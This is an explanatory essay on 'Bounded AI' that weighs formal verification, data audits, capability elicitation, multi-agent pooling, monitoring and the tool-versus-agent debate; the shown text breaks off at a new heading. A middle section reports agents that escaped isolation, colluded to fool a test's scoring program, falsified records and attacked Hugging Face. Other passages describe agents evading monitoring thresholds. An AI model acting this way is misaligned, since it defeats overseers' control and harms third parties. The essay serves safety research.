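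"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including any uncertainty about those surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a limit on the probability of harm, and others can check the result.

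The guarantee covers effects, so the AI itself could be very capable. This fits the four-cell specification for Bounded AI, which also covers effects. For the drug-discovery assistant, the specification might require that no compound leave the laboratory without human approval. The world model would then have to include the robot arm, the storage cabinets and the computer that controls them, which seems manageable.

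Proving that a new drug won't harm patients would be much harder, because it would take an accurate mathematical model of the human body. Proving that the drug assistant can't manipulate its reviewer, which is one of the forbidden skills on its list, would take a similar model of how people respond to everything the assistant might write, and nobody has one.

Any mistake in the world model also carries over into the proof. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that good predictions don't make a world model safe, because errors in its observations, its memory or its account of how things change can lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents should learn world models that people can analyse mathematically, and should correct those models with experience. It cites early results in which researchers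 could measure how far a learned model departed from the original, but presents the combined approach as a vision.

### What happened to Britain's Safeguarded AI programme?

The best-funded attempt to put these ideas into practice has changed direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, backs the *Safeguarded AI* programme with £59 million, according to ARIA's page on it. Dalrymple started the programme in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verifiable "gatekeepers".

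In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why he dropped the plan to fund a team that would train AI for this work. Each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected, so he thought ordinary commercial models would soon have most of the skills he needed.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that the programme has moved the £18 million set aside for that training into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for physical systems such as energy grids and made cybersecurity the main application. It had hoped that the most dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available, but no longer believes this. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several theory projects as closed, others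 as active, and cybersecurity funding as open on a rolling basis. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Its main aim is now to use AI to prove that software is correct. This is narrower than proving AI systems safe but has a better record. Ammann cites HACMS, an American defence research programme that used verified software such as seL4, the small core of an operating system. The verified parts withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter, but the work needed to prove a program correct grew quickly with its size.

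AI may reduce that work. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, relaying a report by Ars Technica, describes a four-week project in which AI agents helped prove security properties of the Signal messaging app's protocol. The proofs covered parts of the protocol, not the whole app. When the researchers applied the method to older versions with known flaws, it identified the flaws, and no proof was possible.

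Verified software could make a stronger container for a Bounded AI. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall, which could protect connections between parts of a power grid or a water system. A similar barrier around the drug assistant's computer would make it less important to know exactly how good the assistant is at hacking, but the assistant could still talk an operator into opening the barrier.

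### Does Rice's theorem make such proofs impossible?

Some people take Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation from the early 1950s, to rule out any proof of this kind. Under the theorem, if some programs have a given property of behaviour and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has that property.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever send a forbidden message. Such a checker would also solve a problem that Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable, which is telling whether any given program will ever finish. For any program, one could write a second program that runs the first with its messages blocked, and sends the forbidden message only if the first one finishes. Checking the second program would therefore show whether the first one finishes.

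*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that no verifier can certify safe behaviour over all possible inputs. This conclusion is too strong if it means that nobody can ever verify a particular system. The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but a developer has to verify only one and can design it to make the proof easier. For example, people have proved important facts about what the seL4 kernel does.

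*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) shows that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI will always satisfy a given standard, and argues that developers should build systems with guarantees from the start. A checker may also answer "don't know", so a regulator could refuse every system that lacks a proof. This would turn away some safe systems but would not require solving the halting problem.

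The amount of computation that verification requires is a more practical obstacle. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. For one theoretical class of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can also grow exponentially. These are worst cases, and according to the paper, some restricted systems may be much easier to verify.

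A proof of a capability bound would also have to cover what the model could do with better tools or further training, so proving that the current model never writes an exploit would not be enough. It is easier to prove what a fixed piece of software around the model will let through.

### Checking what went into the model

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to facts about how a program is written, such as its length. Auditors can likewise count a model's parameters, add up the computation used in training, and inspect the training data without having to predict the model's behaviour. Inspecting the data also avoids much of the problem of elicitation, because no prompt can draw out a fact that a model never learned and can't work out or look up.

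A record of the computation used to train a system can help set a rough upper limit on its capabilities. If many earlier models were trained with more computation and all stayed below a dangerous level, a new model trained with less will probably stay below it too. But this evidence has the same weaknesses as Aguirre's compute caps.

Auditors can learn more about particular capabilities from the training data, but removing only some of the data on a subject may have almost no effect. OpenAI gave gpt-oss about half the usual amount of several kinds of biology data. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, which had received the full amount and did about as well on general tests. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would suggest. The two models may have differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive. The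 much more thorough filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, had a large effect.

Auditors should therefore ask how much relevant text remains in the data, because the amount removed can be misleading. A random sample isn't enough to establish this for a very large collection. If auditors read 3,000 random documents and find nothing about the forbidden subject, it could still appear in up to 0.1% of documents by the 3/*n* formula, or a million documents in a collection of a billion. Auditors would have to search the whole collection with software, which can miss relevant text just as filters do.

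Outsiders also need to know that the records belong to the model in use. Ammann raises the same problem for mathematical proofs, which are of little use to a regulator who can't tell whether they apply to the actual system. She mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement without revealing the private information behind it. These could help if a developer refuses to share its training data.

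Combining several kinds of check would help most if they failed for different reasons. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two safeguards fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of the separate chances. If testing and a data audit each miss a dangerous capability one time in 20, independently of each other, both would miss it one time in 400. But the failures won't always be independent. If nobody has thought of a capability, neither the testers nor the auditors will look for it.

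## Do the bounds hold once systems get tools, more compute and partners?

Tests, proofs and data audits describe a system as it was when someone examined it. Bagiński and Shovelain therefore also ask how stable a bound is, since later changes could move the system out of the safe and useful zone.

Many of these changes affect only the joint system, not the model itself, and they can raise some capabilities while lowering others. For example, if a developer gives the laboratory assistant a better browser and also monitors its written reasoning, the assistant will probably be better informed and less able to deceive.

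### Software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores with two kinds of surrounding software. With the standard version, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, its best score was 62.7%. With the other version, which uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense long histories, it scored 99.9% at a lower cost. On the "low" reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% with the standard version and 98.0% with the other.

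Neither version gave the model any information about the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar improvement in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when its software retained reasoning and condensed its history. ARC Prize uses the standard version to compare companies' models on equal terms. For a safety bound, the higher score matters more, because users will look for the software that works best.

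A model that can run code can also make its own tools. In another setup, Astra wrote programs to read the board, search for moves and plan ahead. ARC Prize describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The laboratory assistant runs computer searches for new compounds, so it may well need to run code too. Its makers can decide which tools to give it but can't list in advance every tool it might write.

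### Larger computing budgets

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may use on a task. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that such limits can lead testers to substantially underestimate models' hacking ability. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

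AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is an average gain of about 5.4 percentage points each time the token budget doubles, over about 4.6 doublings. A regulator that limits the success rate to 10% would approve the model if it were tested at the smaller budget and reject it at the larger one. The larger budget would be too expensive for few attackers, since AISI's 50-million-token runs cost about $10 on average.

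AISI's later study, *More compute, more capability*, measured time horizons as METR does, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. For the best models on narrow cyber tasks, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small budget cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network described earlier, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

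This matters most for bounds on autonomy, since autonomy is largely the ability to complete long tasks without help. The laboratory assistant's score of 4 for autonomy is reassuring only if testers gave it as much computing time as it will have in use. Newer models also gain more from extra computing time than older ones did, so a margin that was wide enough for one generation may be too narrow for the next.

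More computing time does not help on every task. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing time helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. If that is right, the laboratory assistant might gain a lot in chemistry, where it can test compounds, and much less in persuasion, where it may never learn whether a different argument would have worked on someone else. AISI didn't test persuasion, so this is only a plausible guess.

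The developer can include a token limit in the bound and enforce it on its own computers, but anyone who downloads the model can ignore the limit.

### Further training and new domains

An update meant to improve one capability can also move a model across a bound on another. AISI found that newer models improved on average but did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. Each version therefore has its own strengths and weaknesses, and a developer can't assume that last year's weaknesses remain. Further training can also restore knowledge that a developer had removed by unlearning.

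Training can strengthen unintended behaviour. OpenAI trains its agents to communicate with each other, and its investigators found that "significant unintended communication" increased sharply during training (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Testers checking a bound on one agent's abilities would miss such a change unless they also looked at what several agents did together.

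Moving a system to a new domain can make it dangerous without changing its profile. Suppose a company puts the laboratory assistant, still at level 9 in reasoning, 4 in autonomy and 2 in persuasion, in charge of a factory that makes medicines. In the laboratory, a mistake spoiled one small sample, and a reviewer could take a day to approve each experiment. The factory makes thousands of doses an hour, and some decisions can't wait for a reviewer. The possible effects are larger and harder to interrupt, so two cells of the four-cell specification have changed, and level 4 in autonomy may now be too high.

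Bagiński and Shovelain leave the safe reuse of bounded systems to further research. A cautious rule would be to treat a system moved to a new setting as a new system that needs its own specification and tests, even when every number in its old profile is still correct.

### Pooling two safe systems

The worked example had a second safe system, a logistics agent that reroutes deliveries by itself. Suppose it works with the laboratory assistant, and the pair has the higher of their two scores on each capability.

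| | Reasoning | Autonomy | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory assistant | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Logistics agent | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Both together | 9 | 8 | 2 |

The pair meets the first danger rule because its reasoning score is at least 8 and its autonomy score is at least 7. Its scores also add up to 19, which is over the alternative rule's limit of 17.

Pooling in this way can't take a group above a cap that every member meets. The problem arises because the two systems qualify under different sets of caps. A regulator could require all systems that can communicate to meet the same set, but no safe set allows both systems, so the regulator would have to keep them from communicating.

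*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents that can't reach a forbidden capability separately may be able to reach it together. In the smallest example, there are three capabilities, and anyone with the first two can obtain the third, which is forbidden. If each agent has a different one of the first two, both pass an individual check, but together they can obtain the third. The paper concludes that checking components one by one gives no formal guarantee about the whole system, however carefully each component is designed.

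Developers already build agents this way. Many agents can load "skills", add-ons for particular jobs. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) considers one skill that can read files and another that can send data over a network. Each skill passes a policy against leaking files on its own, but an agent with both fails it. Whether the agent would attempt a leak depended mainly on the model. In one comparison, the agent complied most often, 17 times out of 18, when it had no skills installed. Pooling scores therefore shows what a combination makes possible, which is what a capability bound concerns, but not how likely the harm is.

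### How well do the parts cooperate?

Taking the higher score assumes that the partners always give each task to whichever is better at it and lose nothing in passing it on. Real teams of language models often do worse. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams fell short by 6.3% to 41.1% even when they were told which member was the expert. They tended to compromise instead of following the expert, and larger teams did this more.

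*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using the same tools, instructions and computing budget. Teams did up to 80.8% better than single agents on financial reasoning and up to 70% worse on sequential planning. Every type of team tested did worse at planning. Financial analysis divides easily into separate parts, whereas each step of a plan depends on the steps before it.

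Poor teamwork among AI systems offers some protection, because many harmful projects require a long plan. But the protection depends on how people organise the team. Mistakes grew 17.2 times in teams whose members worked independently, and 4.4 times in teams with a coordinator who checked the work. Adding a good coordinator could therefore make a group much more capable without improving any of its members.

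The improvement on financial reasoning also shows that a team can do better than the higher-score rule predicts. The rule gives two copies of the laboratory assistant a pooled score of (9, 4, 2), the same as one copy. If checking each other's work let them complete much longer tasks, their joint autonomy might rise to 7, which would make the pair dangerous. Pooling scores is a quick way to find risky combinations, but a group that passes still needs testing as a group.

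Pooling the scores of a system's parts makes sense only when the parts work towards the same end. A human reviewer is more autonomous and more persuasive than the laboratory assistant, so pooling their scores would make every supervised system look dangerous. The reviewer's job is to restrain the assistant, so their scores combine only if the assistant persuades the reviewer to help it.

### General capability from many narrow agents

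Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) take the idea of pooling much further in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argue that artificial general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that pass work to each other. In their example, one agent finds market news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third runs code to look for trends. A coordinating agent then writes a financial report that none of the agents could have produced alone.

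Economics may favour general ability emerging from groups of specialised agents, because businesses will often choose a cheap specialist over an expensive general model. Shared communication standards make it easier for agents to find each other and exchange work. General ability could build up slowly as agents gain skills, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces better software for coordinating them. People might also fill gaps in a group's abilities by doing narrow jobs towards goals set by its agents.

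This directly challenges bounding, since a world of carefully limited specialists would provide the components for a general system. Some proposals use the same design to provide general services safely, but in those, people assemble the limited parts deliberately. Tomašev and colleagues worry more about a patchwork that forms by itself, because people may not recognise it. They suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems in many fields that no member can solve alone, and for clusters that keep exchanging large amounts of information.

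Their remedies form four layers, since they expect any single measure to fail sometimes.

- The marketplace where agents deal with each other would be separate from the open internet, with monitored gateways between them. Each agent would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, and permissions that match a registered role. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or halt activity when, for example, agents suddenly began to exchange far more work.
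- Each agent would have to meet minimum standards before joining, including resistance to manipulation and a reliable way to stop it.
- Independent overseers would monitor the whole network and keep some of their warning thresholds secret, because agents might learn to stay just below a published one.
- Laws and insurance would make owners responsible for harm that their agents cause together.

Some of these measures would help keep bounded systems apart. Tomašev and colleagues suggest dividing the marketplace into sections, so that an agent that runs code can't directly call one with access to data. A regulator could separate the laboratory assistant from the logistics agent in the same way, and registering each system's role would make it harder to move either one into a new domain unnoticed.

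Tomašev and colleagues think a network of agents might be easier to govern than a single powerful AI, because overseers can see the messages between agents more easily than the reasoning inside a model. They admit that many of the measures are undeveloped. They also describe a risk of leakage, because the agents' market is valuable only if they can affect the outside world, and every means of doing so is a possible way out. Their plan works only for agents that stay in the supervised market and communicate through its channels.

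### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and other models, including one for internal use only. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

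These were frontier agents chosen for a hacking test, and OpenAI ran them without the same safeguards as its public models. The incident therefore doesn't test Bounded AI, but it shows what a large group of agents can do without anyone organising it.

Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the group and sent over a thousand messages. Many had received impossible tasks by accident, which gave them a common interest in fooling the program that scored the test. METR believes the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how that program worked.

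The agents also divided the work. One of them became a coordinator, though nobody at OpenAI had given it that role, and while it was active it gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 randomly chosen agents that METR looked at, 9 had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator.

METR concludes that the group of agents reached milestones that its members could not have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Many of the agents were copies of the same few models, so taking the highest score on each capability would have predicted little benefit from grouping them. The benefit came from having many agents, sharing information and dividing the work, which a single agent's profile doesn't measure.

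METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, though it says they are often unreliable, and its data was missing a small fraction of the activity. The exact figures may be slightly wrong, but such errors would hardly change the overall findings.

### Stopping a system in time

Bagiński and Shovelain want interruption as a second safeguard for systems that may be too close to the upper edge of the zone. People must monitor the system well enough to predict its effects, recognise early enough that the effects will be harmful, and then be able to prevent them. Interruption works only if

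time to notice + time to find the source + time to stop it < time until unacceptable damage.

In July, OpenAI took far too long to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack began on 11 July, and the agents had administrative control of several Hugging Face computer clusters in under 13 hours, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face noticed the attack and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI then contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and it identified its agents as the source the next day, nine days after the attack began.

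Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and activity fell. METR does not know why so many ended then, but OpenAI can't have ended them in response to the attack, because it did not yet know about it.

The earliest useful warning was that agents were communicating when they should have been isolated. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the breach had emerged more than two months earlier, and OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The 70,000 messages over five days came to 14,000 a day, which about ten people could have read in eight-hour shifts at 20 seconds each. Understanding the messages would have taken longer, but an automatic circuit breaker set to react to any contact between agents could have halted the test on the first evening.

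The company that runs the agents has to notice a problem itself. Hugging Face could defend its own computers but could not switch off agents on OpenAI's. Stopping a group is also harder than stopping one agent, because an agent may already have passed its work to others. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want overseers to track every task an agent delegates. The overseers also need records that the agents can't alter. METR found that agents trying to fool the scoring program had made small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated.

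Limiting a system's abilities can make it easier to notice. Bagiński and Shovelain describe a half-serious proposal to train a scientific AI only on texts translated into Sumerian, an ancient language that almost nobody uses. A second, weaker model would translate its answers into English, but only if they concerned medical research. If the AI escaped, it would have trouble manipulating people, and any new Sumerian text on the internet would reveal its presence. With a distinctive sign like this, OpenAI might have known in July whose agents were attacking Hugging Face.

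Bagiński and Shovelain expect bounded systems to be generally easier to stop. They think people can probably still interrupt many systems that are somewhat too capable to be safe unsupervised, which leaves a margin for error. The July incident is consistent with this, since very capable agents outpaced their overseers, but there was no weaker group to compare them with. The agents also relied on computer skills, which the laboratory assistant is supposed to lack. A group of such assistants would probably have taken much longer to break into another company, if they managed it at all.

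The margin still depends on monitoring. With the monitoring OpenAI had in July, even a system that needed a week to do serious damage would have finished before anyone identified it. Bounding the agents' hacking skill might not have kept them apart either, because they set up the message board with only the ordinary permissions they needed to install software. Several bounded systems with a similar connection could begin to pool their abilities, and their makers would have to detect the contact itself, before any of the systems did anything harmful.

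## Would bounded systems be useful enough for developers to accept the bounds?

Filtering training data, testing thoroughly, building separate systems for separate jobs and monitoring every contact between agents all cost money. Developers will pay for this only if bounded systems are valuable enough or if someone forces them to. Bagiński and Shovelain therefore want an AI that is demonstrably valuable enough to make up for giving up the usual kind, with little loss of short-term profit. In early 2025, they judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had no interest in systems that are safe because they are bounded. They hope a working alternative would change this by replacing the "race to AGI" as the way people think about AI progress.

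### Tools and services

The idea that limited AI could provide most of the benefit is older than today's language models. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised the organisation that later became MIRI for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. Both kinds of program calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. An agent carries out that action, while a tool only shows the user its results. Google Maps, for example, plans routes far better than Karnofsky can, but he decides whether to follow them. He thought a general AI working as a tool could be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent.

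Some people had told Karnofsky that a tool would still have to act to collect data. He replied that it could work with the data it had and explain what else people should collect. People could then let it collect some data by itself, and stop reviewing particular steps once those had proved reliable. This is close to Bounded AI, which also lets a system act by itself within limits that people understand.

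A commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that driving directions are easy to judge, but that much of the benefit of a very capable tool would come from large, complicated plans that people follow without fully understanding them. Someone could then carry out a harmful plan without knowing it, even though the tool never acted.

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people value AI for the services it performs, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability. Many specialised services could together cover everything a general agent might do, especially if some developed new services. He concluded that self-improving general agents offer "no compelling value".

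Self-driving cars illustrate how Drexler expects such services to improve. The manufacturer collects experience from the whole fleet, trains better software centrally, tests it and sends it to every car. A thousand cars gather experience a thousand times as fast as one, and no car has to learn by itself. A bounded laboratory assistant could improve the same way. Its abilities would stay fixed while it worked, so it could not slowly learn to persuade its reviewers, and its makers could test each new version against the bound.

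Drexler expected developers to go beyond services. He thought general agents were likely to appear "unless actively prevented", because many people want to build them and advanced services would make that easier. He also saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents.

Aguirre makes the most optimistic claim about benefits. In "Engineering the future", a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, he writes that "we may lose surprisingly little" by not building AGI. He argues that people have barely begun to use what current systems can do, and that some of the most capable systems, such as those for speech recognition and scientific prediction, are already fairly narrow. The world also has plenty of nuclear physicists and medical researchers, who could achieve far more with better tools. Aguirre expects Tool AI to remain an enormous industry, in which companies make smaller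 models better and more specialised instead of building bigger ones.

He admits that cures for many diseases would take longer, and considers this a real loss. But people could still build AGI later, once they know how to do so safely, whereas they might not recover from building it too early. This is a good argument for humanity as a whole, but it's less attractive to someone who will die before the cure arrives, or to a company whose investors expect a return within a few years.

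### What specialised systems have achieved

AlphaFold is the best evidence that a narrow system can be extremely useful. In a 2020 international contest in predicting protein structures, AlphaFold 2 had a median accuracy score of 92.4 out of 100. Google DeepMind has since released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold 3, announced in 2024, also predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, including possible drugs. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaFold 3 was at least 50% more accurate at this than earlier methods.

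AlphaFold also needed only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's computation. Bagiński and Shovelain speculate that bounded designs may use resources more efficiently because they concentrate on what the task requires, and AlphaFold fits that idea. But its designers had a large public collection of known protein structures to train on and a clear measure of success, and few jobs offer both.

Microsoft's medical system, MAI-DxO, is less clear evidence for bounding. Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft AI, reports in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that it correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors diagnosed about 20% and needed many more expensive tests. These are the company's own results, and the doctors in its study worked without the colleagues or reference books they would normally have.

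MAI-DxO is software that directs other companies' general models through the steps of a diagnosis, so it isn't a specialised model either. Microsoft's researchers reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 diagnosed about 79% of these cases correctly by itself and 80% with MAI-DxO, which cut the cost of the tests by about 70%. (The 85% came from a setting that put accuracy first.) The specialised software therefore mainly saved money, while most of the diagnostic skill came from a general model that could also write computer programs or persuasive letters. A hospital could still use MAI-DxO as a bounded joint system if the surrounding software let through only diagnoses and requests for tests.

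Other comparisons between general and specialised models also favour the general ones. When OpenAI trained copies of gpt-oss specially for biology and hacking, o3 did better on nearly every test. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became outstanding at hacking, reportedly without any training on security tasks. None of these comparisons controlled for model size, so they don't show that specialised training is useless. But customers will buy whatever works best, and if next year's general model does a job better than this year's specialised one, specialising gives a developer only a brief advantage. AlphaFold's advantage is more likely to last, because the text that general models learn from has little in common with predicting a protein's structure.

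### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Microsoft has come closer than any other large developer to adopting the language of bounding. In his November 2025 post, Suleyman said the company was aiming for "humanist superintelligence", by which he meant systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and have real restrictions on autonomy. He contrasted this with "an unbounded and unlimited entity" and argued that a series of specialised systems would be easier to align and contain. He hoped this approach would bring almost all the benefits of AI without the most extreme risks.

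Two of the three applications he described, medicine and clean energy, are recognisable domains. The third is not specific to a domain. It is an AI companion that would help everyone learn, work and feel supported, and would disagree with its user when that was in the user's interest. It would need broad knowledge and a good understanding of human psychology, which Bagiński and Shovelain want to keep out of their laboratory assistant. It might still be safe if it were weak in other ways.

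In June 2026, *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026) announced seven models that Microsoft had developed itself, along with plans for a "superintelligence lab". Most have a particular function. TechRadar's *‘We need an AI that places humanity first’* (2026) lists models for images, voice and transcription, and one for programming. It also describes Microsoft Discovery, a platform on which specialised agents form and test scientific hypotheses for industries such as food and energy. Discovery comes closest to what Suleyman promised in November.

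But one of the seven is a general reasoning model. Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes it as the company's first large language model, with about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active at a time. According to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, developers can connect it to outside software, and it came third on a mathematics benchmark in Microsoft's own tests.

Microsoft's next model, MAI-Base-2, is larger still, with 2.8 trillion total parameters according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying Business Insider. In October, Suleyman told employees that the model outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after training with a quarter of the computation. Outsiders can't check the comparison because Microsoft made it privately, but the claim shows that the company is competing on general capability.

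Some specialisation happens only after a general model has been built. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's superintelligence team, wants to build frontier models and then tune them for particular industries. Tuning a general model for medicine may make it better at medicine, but it doesn't remove its other abilities.

Microsoft also has commercial reasons to want strong general models. The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence* mentions the cost of running AI services and the risk of depending on outside suppliers whose models increasingly control the work done in Microsoft's software. A narrow model for each task would not end that dependence.

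The company has kept the name humanist superintelligence. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), a keynote transcript, uses it to mean advanced capabilities "explicitly designed to serve people". In September, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for the company's models. Neither the purpose nor the code limits capability, because a model of any strength could serve people and follow a code of conduct. Suleyman had described the underlying difficulty in his first post, where he wrote that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely.

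### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will outcompete tools because they are more useful and more intelligent. The first part of the argument uses Amdahl's law, which limits how much improving one part of a process can speed up the whole. If human work takes a share *h* of the total time, improving everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for a human can become at most twice as fast by improving everything else.

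The human step also takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI improves. Suppose the laboratory assistant needs nine days for each experiment and the reviewer needs one. Removing the reviewer would save 10% of the time. If a better assistant needs only one day, removing the reviewer would save half.

Amdahl's law can also be a reason to keep the human. If it takes ten years to bring a drug to market, mostly because of trials, and human review of the assistant's experiments adds a month, removing the reviewer saves less than 1% of the time. The pressure to remove people should therefore be weakest where other slow steps are unavoidable, and strongest in fields such as software, trading and war. Gwern reports that the US Air Force found it extremely difficult to hire enough people to oversee its drones, and that there were signs that human control was becoming a formality.

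People may also stop contributing anything useful. Gwern describes chess contests in which each human player worked with a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people mainly chose among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, human mistakes, even slips with the mouse, decided many games. A laboratory reviewer who is a worse chemist than the assistant might likewise reject good experiments. But the reviewer is there to prevent harm, so losing some of those experiments could be acceptable, though a company under pressure from competitors may disagree.

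Gwern also argues that being able to act makes a system better at learning. An assistant that chooses its next experiment can learn more from 100 experiments than one that receives 100 results chosen in advance. An agent can also choose not to act, so with enough experience to know when acting helps, it should do at least as well as a tool.

Bagiński and Shovelain avoid part of this argument because they don't forbid agency. Their laboratory assistant can choose its experiments, so it gets much of the advantage in learning, although it has to stay inside its domain. But Gwern's last point applies to any bound. If *B* is the set of strategies open to a bounded system and *U* is a larger set that contains all of them, then

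best result in *U* ≥ best result in *B*.

Price and trust also affect whether developers would accept the bounds. A system with more abilities usually costs more to train and run. Customers may also pay extra for a system that lacks a particular ability, just as a client might prefer an accountant who can't hack the accounts. Bounded systems can compete on these terms if customers care about the missing ability and can verify that it is missing, which is difficult with current tests.

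Bagiński and Shovelain list three problems that critics have raised with Tool AI, one of which is outside incentives. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that companies make AI agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. A tool can also become an agent without anyone planning it. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post routinely writes programs that answer a question, and once a program answers reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible.

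The term "tool" is also vague, so companies can follow a rule about tools to the letter while defeating its purpose. Suppose the rule requires a person to approve every action, and a company has one employee approve 500 actions an hour. The employee has about seven seconds for each, so in practice the AI makes the decisions.

The remaining problem comes from the system itself, because being an agent helps with most goals. *Tools want to become agents* gives a simple version of the argument. Someone asks a tool for the best plan their resources allow. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be better at the work than anything else they own, so the best plan may well be to let it do the work. A tool that is good at planning could recommend this even if it doesn't want power.

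Bagiński and Shovelain claim that Bounded AI greatly reduces these problems but does not remove them. The claim is most convincing for vagueness, because the four-cell specification replaces the word "tool" with stated limits on effects. A system that lacks the skill to modify or copy itself also has less opportunity to become a different kind of system. Bounding changes the commercial incentive least. The owner of the logistics agent could earn more if the agent also negotiated prices with suppliers, so the owner would have a reason to ask for a higher limit on persuasion.

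### The work developers most want to automate

Software is a large market for AI and one of the high-risk domains, since the skills for repairing programs overlap with those for attacking them. Anthropic could sell Claude Opus 5 without having trained it on cyber tasks, but doing more to keep a model from writing exploits might also weaken the programming skills that customers pay for.

Bounding is even harder to reconcile with automating AI research. Bagiński and Shovelain exclude AI safety research as a whole because people understand it too poorly to check the results, and much the same applies to research that makes AI more capable. A developer that doesn't automate this research may fall behind in everything else. Suppose a company that keeps to the bounds doubles its systems' efficiency each year, while a competitor with automated researchers triples it. After three years, the competitor's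 systems will be 27 times as efficient as at the start, while the first company's will be only 8 times as efficient.

Drexler disputes that automating research requires general agents. He thinks AI research, like other engineering, consists of many separate tasks that specialised tools can perform, and that people can guide and monitor the work without taking part in every step. If he is right, a careful developer could keep up with competitors while using only bounded systems. But the models that Anthropic and METR test for the ability to automate research are general-purpose, and people could use even a collection of narrow research tools to build an unbounded system. Drexler accepts that the AI services he proposes would include the ability to build one.

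### What if other developers refuse?

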